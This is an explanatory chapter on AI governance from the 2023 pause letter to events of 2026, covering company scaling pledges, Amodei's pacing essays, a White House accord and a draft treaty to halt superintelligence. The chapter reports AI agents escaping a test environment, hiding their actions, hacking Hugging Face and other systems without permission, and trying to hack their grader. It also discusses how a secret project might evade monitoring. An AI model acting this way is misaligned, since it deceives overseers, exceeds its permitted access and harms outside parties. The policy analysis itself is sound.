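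## AI companies: from the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 promises to slow down

In March 2023 a group of AI researchers and others asked companies to stop improving a product that millions of people were already using, whereas the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria were asking colleagues to give up something that didn't exist. No leading AI company stopped. But by September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower progress, and that autumn Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

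### The letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important company. If the companies wouldn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue, and companies and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules.

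More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and Elon Musk. Hardly anyone running a leading AI project signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a few weeks later that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, shortly before the letter came out, and he launched it in July.

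Distrust would have been enough to prevent a pause in 2023, even if the companies' leaders thought the next model might be dangerous, because no company had a reliable way to check whether its rivals were training a new model. Disbelief in the danger doesn't explain the lack of a pause very well. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though they could still have thought that the next model would be harmless.

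### Promises to stop at a threshold

Later in 2023 the companies began to make promises of their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, borrowed the idea of containment levels from biology laboratories. Models with more dangerous abilities would need stricter safeguards, and if the models outgrew the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up. OpenAI published a similar framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that they would choose themselves.

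Promises like these are easy to make early. A company that thinks the threshold is years away gives up nothing by signing, and people who disagree about today's models may still agree on what would be too dangerous. The company has to give something up only when a model reaches the threshold, and it can then rewrite its own promise.

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it didn't make sense for one company to make such a promise while its competitors raced ahead. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic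 went from promising to drop out of the race if necessary to promising only to burn a lead.

The thresholds did have some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that a new model would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and stronger protections against misuse. A threshold could lead a company to spend money on safeguards, but the company didn't trust its rivals enough to stay bound by a promise to stop.

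### A ban the builders didn't sign

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter statement. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They set no date. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

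The heads of the leading companies didn't sign this one either. Some had said publicly that they were trying to build superintelligence, and Meta had put the word in the name of its AI laboratory. Assurances that competitors would stop too might not persuade such a company, since a ban would take away its goal. Their decision not to sign seems to reflect desire or private gain more than distrust, although nobody tested this by offering the companies a ban that would bind them all.

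### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which quotes the statement. Critics pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could, in theory, stop themselves, but the signatories described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

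The danger also became easier to see that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. As Martin describes it, the agents broke out of a closed environment to cheat on their tasks and concealed what they were doing. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. Other companies had milder incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got into outside systems without permission during tests, and Meta also disclosed an incident.

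In early September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI models pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Resigning is an act of individual restraint that usually slows a company very little. Coxon's resignation had more effect than Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos, partly because Coxon was free to give his reasons.

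### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay a few days later, on 12 September. He said two things had convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, because he thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

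Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees, including offices, badges and laptops. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did. Second, with help from their governments, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

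The first step would provide some of the verification that the second needs. But a company could take that step without restraining itself, because it could let evaluators into every meeting and keep developing AI as fast as before.

Amodei also argued that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from today's models, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

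This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one against the 2023 letter, whose signatories also wanted time to write rules and set up oversight. That work doesn't require capable models to study, and much of it was still undone three and a half years later. If the best time to slow down is when models are strong enough to learn from but still weak enough to control, companies and governments need to prepare before then.

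### Who agreed and who didn't

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to bring in embedded evaluators (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He said that pacing didn't mean stopping, and that he expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, because safety work has costs. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

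The executives had agreed on a word, but none of them had said how much slower progress should be or what they would give up to slow it. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they had only wanted rules that suited them.

Trump opposed slowing down because China would catch up, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also said that "very negative forces" were stirring up fears about things that wouldn't happen. This disbelief makes his concern about China much harder to address. Evidence that China would hold back might reassure someone who feared both China and AI, but it would matter less to someone who saw no danger in AI.

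Chinese officials weren't receptive either. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) reports that they called the appeals fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". They had some reason to distrust a proposal to slow down together from Amodei, whose essay also describes a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world.

Amodei accepted that if American companies alone slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. He later estimated that this lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research, so using up even a full year's lead would give him only the minimum he hoped for. Any more time would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that held China back, such as the export controls on advanced chips that Amodei favours.

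### Is it legal to slow down together?

On 18 September four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs see the essay and the three replies as the main part of an illegal deal between competitors, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. (SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.) They object to rivals agreeing among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

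Four executives have said publicly that everyone should slow down, but none has said by how much, so their statements are weak evidence of a deal. A detailed pact would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and improving their products more slowly is a way of competing less. Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to enable them. Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

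Altman was right about many kinds of safety work, since companies can test their models and let in evaluators without an agreement. A joint speed limit requires one, and slowing down is the measure a company is least willing to adopt alone. The plaintiffs' preferred alternatives were individual restraint, which the companies said put them at a competitive disadvantage, and regulation, which the president didn't want. The parties were at risk of a failed agreement, one of the five ways to fail, before they had drafted anything.

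Individual companies did hold back when something had visibly gone wrong. On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. A pause is easier to justify to colleagues and investors after an escape than after a warning.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino lists the four layers of control that it recommends for companies building the most capable models:

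- Internal controls would monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- A separate team inside the company would check that those controls worked.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside would check them again.
- A committee of independent board members would receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company fixed any problems.

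The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. The accord acknowledges that governments may eventually turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

The accord provides for an outside auditor, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. But the auditor's job is to check whether a company's controls work, and a company with good controls could still be moving too fast. None of the accord's four layers sets a speed limit, a capability level at which to stop, or a penalty for breaking the promise. That helps explain why Zuckerberg could sign the accord two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the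 companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### What slowing down would cost the companies

The companies were also trying to raise enormous sums. According to Basu, Anthropic used its leaked share prospectus to set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf adds that the company had been boasting of a potential $30 trillion market and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. Its shares began trading in November.

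Altman said OpenAI would put off its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". This removed one source of pressure, since a private company doesn't have to justify a slow quarter to public shareholders. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Those investors would also expect growth, giving the company a strong reason to release something new.

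But a company can also gain from a slowdown. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A limit that kept the companies in their existing order would benefit the leader, and it might also prevent stricter laws, such as the ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing. Amodei may still have been sincere, but calling for a joint slowdown is weaker evidence of restraint than accepting a disadvantage that rivals haven't accepted.

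People inside the companies were also worried about safety. On the day of the White House accord, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents started breaking into other organisations' computers.

Keeping a dangerous model off the market isn't enough, because the company can still use it to build the next one. Customers would see the company holding back while recursive self-improvement continued.

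### Fourteen days and six weeks

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei addressed internal use directly. He outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. The government or licensed testers would examine the models, companies would have to accept embedded evaluators, and the government could block training or release if the danger was too great.

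The law would also require a waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. He wanted to prevent what he called full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. The wait would give people a chance to find a model's faults before it could pass them on.

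Amodei knew that laws take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In the meantime, Anthropic would experiment with its own waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier, it wouldn't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

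The company had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

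This is the clearest case so far of an AI company giving up part of its lead without being forced to by an accident. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week pause would use up about half its lead. But outsiders can't easily tell what the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so scandalous that somebody would probably expose it. The embedded evaluators, who had started work by then, could help settle this if Anthropic let them publish what they saw. A third commenter noted that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than the delay.

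### How much time would this buy?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the model of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

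| | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **60 to 90 day wait, by law** | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
| **14-day wait** | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

The first row generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The second assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, though Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges.

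The six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller effect in the model, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's researchers keep finding better methods during those six weeks, and the delayed training run can use them.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates a longer total delay from the 14-day wait than Lifland does. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will take AI past the point where anyone can stop it, so six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. He considers this estimate generous and still finds the delay hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits. In practice, Anthropic could keep using its previous model, so its research would continue with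 tools that were two weeks out of date. That makes Lifland's smaller figure more plausible.

Short delays also do little harm. Roughly 0.75% of people die each year, so delaying a safe superintelligence by two months is worth it for people now alive if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.13 percentage points. Two months of careful testing might well do that. But the waiting period can be a good idea and still be far too short. Lifland supports it but expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China.

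### Why not stop?

Häggström makes the simpler objection that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever the competition does. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50. After the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85, and he thinks the driver should stop the car.

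Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. The first reason is based on distrust and would be much weaker if China verifiably stopped too. The second is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a delay, because the benefits would still come later. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third. A modest slowdown may be enough if careful work can make the risks "very small" within a year or two, as Amodei hopes, but it would only postpone a disaster if that work would take decades.

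A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Amodei's refusal to stop alone. Suppose Amodei thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Quitting would then seem to leave the job to someone more dangerous, but Anthropic might not win even if it stays. If it has a one in three chance of winning, staying gives AI about a 67% chance of going well overall. Quitting would be better if it raised the chance of AI going well without Anthropic from 60% to more than 67%, for instance by easing the race or alarming governments into acting.

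Whether it would do so depends partly on Anthropic's influence. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of those practices attracted them. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers that a bad trade. He agrees with much of the proposed law but thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate, so its rivals would copy its speed along with safety practices that aren't good enough.

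Mowshowitz also doubts that good management and moderate caution can make the risks as small as Amodei says. Amodei answers that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. In 2023 the company's written promise to pause depended on what its models could do and whether its safeguards had kept up. The newer promise depends on what its leaders believe, and they would have to change their minds while running a company that investors value partly for the models it hasn't built yet.

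## A proposed treaty to halt superintelligence, and the case against it

Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would be a weaker reason to keep building if a treaty stopped those states too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt, published a full draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how close AI can safely get to this ability, so members would also give up work that brings AI much closer to it.

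### What members would agree to

The United States and China would join first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt in other countries, someone there would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add members later, and a technical body would do the daily work. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the draft gives each great power a veto. Other countries would get security and supervised access to AI chips in return for joining. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, could follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

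The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³, to train an existing model further | Forbidden |

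The upper limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by the middle of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. People could keep using the existing models. For a training run in the middle range, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

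Members would have 120 days to find every large group of AI chips and place it under monitoring. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are widely used for AI. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Big data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, but the owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. Members would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed.

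Limiting computation isn't enough if researchers keep finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on training methods that could escape monitoring. Members couldn't fund, publish or teach whatever the technical body prohibited. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but say they see no other way to make a halt last.

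### Checking, enforcing and ending it

Inspectors, cameras and power meters would show how members were using their declared chips. To find undeclared chips, members would depend on spying and on whistleblowers, and they would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. With credible evidence of a hidden project, the Council could call an inspection, and the country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

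A weakness of this last step is that the Council must agree unanimously before it sends inspectors, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would also gather its own intelligence, but the treaty is supposed to relieve suspicion.

Countries that refused to join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them started building superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means" to disrupt the work. Carlsmith, who is more explicit about such means, thinks any serious agreement may have to be backed by the threat of cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres, and that members might even put approved data centres where others could easily destroy them. Such measures would make cheating less attractive, but they could also start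 a war between nuclear powers.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. Development would then resume cautiously in a single, globally monitored project.

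Carlsmith sees a problem with letting AI development resume after a halt. Within one country, a regulator can approve a company's next model without telling its competitors how the model works, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft. No comparably neutral body exists between the United States and China. An inspector who could judge whether an American model was safe would learn a lot about how to build it, and the US government would expect that knowledge to reach China. A treaty that bans all development avoids this problem until the parties want to resume.

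### Why chips are easier to watch than ideas

A government can hide a meeting of ten researchers much more easily than a building that uses as much electricity as a town. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips. It is unclear whether they could find one with the power of 1,000, and finding one below 100 may be quite difficult.

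New chips are also easy to follow, because very few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Anyone who wanted a hidden supply would have to reproduce much of this industry in secret.

Inspectors could also make monitored chips less useful for cheating by limiting the speed of the cables between them. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one. If the cables are slow enough, the owner can keep serving customers but can't train a large new model.

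These advantages shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues are willing to leave groups of 16 H100s unmonitored because, running well, they would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. But they also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. After two years at that rate, the same chips could produce a model in 81 days that would once have taken them two years, and after four years they could do it in nine days. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues wouldn't want. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

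Carlsmith estimates that if a halt limited only computation and algorithms kept improving at roughly their recent pace, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with the paused leader in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half. A halt would probably slow algorithmic improvement, since fewer people would be working on it with fewer chips for experiments, although AI could speed it up again. He concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing a disaster for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades.

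The ban on research is supposed to close this gap, but it is the hardest part of the treaty to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. These checks might catch a company breaking the ban, but they are much less likely to catch a government that has told its own researchers to carry on. Carlsmith compares this problem to the secret Soviet work on biological weapons.

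The draft is also dated. Scher and colleagues wrote it when running an existing model seemed to do little for AI research, so they focused on training. They warned that if AI could automate much of its own development, inspectors would also have to control what finished models were doing, which would be more intrusive. By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, even on the lower estimates. A treaty signed now would therefore need to go further than their draft.

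### Stop first or sign first?

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign the treaty. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures that let each side see more of the other's work.

According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before any agreement with China, to gain time and show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and the group considers the draft treaty one acceptable result. The United States would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

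In a stag hunt, pausing first is a sensible way to begin, because a country that has stopped gives its rival better evidence of its intentions than one that promises to stop if the other does. The plan also limits the damage if China doesn't respond, because the country that paused hasn't committed to stay stopped.

If the American lead is about six months, China could use it up by negotiating slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years, on and off, to negotiate the START treaty of 1991. China might also see the pause as a trick, as Sakharov thought Stalin would have seen an American pause on the hydrogen bomb. The plan therefore works best if the two governments have already discussed what they would want from an agreement.

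### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have started to talk, but not yet about stopping. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower progress, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that he was answering a question about Amodei's essay, in which Amodei also asked the United States to keep advanced chips away from China. They add that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. We can't tell from Guo's answer how China would respond to a halt that bound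 both countries equally.

Later that month Xi Jinping, China's leader, visited Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

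The channel resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers use in a crisis, but two months later neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

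Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that American laboratories need to stay ahead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

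None of this commits either country to build less, but it resembles the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose. A promise to contact each other in an emergency would be useful even if both countries kept building. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

American limits on China's access to chips may also make a treaty harder to verify. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor a second chip supply chain, inside the country that Americans most want to check.

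### Would the enforcers have too much power?

Many people who take the danger seriously still think a treaty like this could leave the world worse off. One fear is that a body strong enough to stop everyone from building AI could use that power for other purposes. Two governments would decide which models anyone on Earth could train, and the draft even allows for chips that the Council could switch off remotely. To enforce the research ban, governments would also have to watch what scientists were thinking about. Carlsmith, who supports restraint in general, finds the surveillance needed to be really sure of compliance with the ban "extremely scary". He is especially worried about plans for one country or coalition to impose restraint on the rest through military dominance.

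Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is far more dangerous. If a company builds a superintelligence that does what it is told, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with very little public oversight. They would limit abuse of the treaty through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and having their powers expire after a set time.

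The two sides are partly comparing the treaty with different things. It would concentrate power more than it is today, but perhaps less than superintelligence would. Whether superintelligence would concentrate power more than the treaty is a factual question, but nobody can settle it in advance. It also matters how bad lasting tyranny would be compared with extinction, a question of values that evidence about AI won't answer.

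### Would the wrong side win?

Amodei's fear about authoritarian states would still apply if they signed. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up America's technological lead, and if China then cheated successfully, the United States would have given up that lead for nothing. Some critics of slowing down add that such rules hold back careful developers most, since careless ones put less effort into obeying them. In an earlier essay, which Carlsmith discusses, Amodei preferred that democracies get clearly ahead first and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their cooperation.

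Supporters of the treaty reply that it freezes everyone, including China, and that the lead is worth little if the winner can't control what it builds. Carlsmith says that misaligned superintelligence "does not respect borders". But he thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit a real trade-off. If there is a reasonable chance that somebody could control superintelligence, it matters who that is.

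Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how large a secret project could grow before anyone found it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues doubted that any large secret government facilities existed yet, but expected some to appear as governments understood what was at stake. Someone who fears secret projects might therefore conclude either that a treaty is hopeless or that it is urgent.

The rest of the disagreement is about values. In the earlier two-country example, A would agree to mutual restraint if it thought a world run by B was merely bad, but not if it thought such a world was no better than extinction. Two people could likewise agree on every probability and still disagree about the treaty because they differ on how bad a world run by a rival would be.

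### Would it end too suddenly, or never?

Another objection is that a halt would only store up progress. Suppose governments banned large training runs for five years but let research continue, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year. When the ban ended, developers could do with one chip what took 243 before the ban. Critics call this stored-up potential an "overhang". Developers could then jump straight to models far more capable than any that people had adapted to, and such a model might escape control more easily.

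To prevent an overhang, the draft treaty would restrict research as well as training and let the Council limit annual chip production worldwide. But existing chips would remain, so a country that left the treaty could start a large training run fairly quickly. Scher and colleagues considered having members scrap their chips, which might force a country that left to spend ten years or more rebuilding before it could start such a run. They decided against it because people would also lose the AI they already use.

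The step-by-step restraint that Carlsmith favours would release the progress gradually. This should work if governments decide together when to move to the next step, but if their agreement collapsed, the world might get the sudden jump that critics fear. Nobody in this dispute wants such a jump, so they disagree only about how likely it is.

Other critics have the opposite worry, that the halt would never end. Experts might take a very long time to agree that superintelligence was safe, and any further conditions that leaders set, such as solving unemployment, could take even longer to meet. Each Council member could also veto any relaxation. A country that was doing well under the halt, or an inspectorate that existed to enforce it, might keep finding reasons to extend it.

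Scher and colleagues answer that a treaty designed for a long halt can still end early, but one designed for a short halt might expire before anyone has solved the problem. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough. Carlsmith believes giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake, but he doesn't expect it to happen because he thinks some development would continue despite any real halt.

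Past government limits on dangerous technology give more support to Carlsmith's expectation that a halt would weaken than to the fear that it would be permanent. American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles, for example, lasted in one form or another from 1972 until they expired in 2026. But whether a permanent halt would be a disaster depends on how much one thinks humanity needs superintelligence. Aguirre, who wants people to build less dangerous tools instead, might regard such a halt as a success.

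### Who dies while the benefits wait?

The last objection is that people are dying now of things a safe superintelligence might cure. This is why Bostrom favours only a short halt, even if the initial risk of catastrophe is very high. He assumes an average person has about 40 years left, and so puts the yearly risk of death at 2.5%. Carlsmith thinks that is too high and uses 0.75%.

Whether a halt would benefit people now alive can depend on which death rate is used. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction if nobody slows down, a risk Scher and colleagues say no government should accept. Suppose also that a ten-year halt would remove this risk entirely, and that superintelligence would then save everyone still alive. At 0.75% a year, about 7% of the people now living would die during the halt, so on average they would be slightly better off with it. At 2.5% a year, 22% would die, and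 they would be worse off. Carlsmith's figure of 0.75% suits a short delay but is too low for a long one, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. Even at 0.75% a year, at least 20% of them would die during a 30-year halt, twice the risk it removed.

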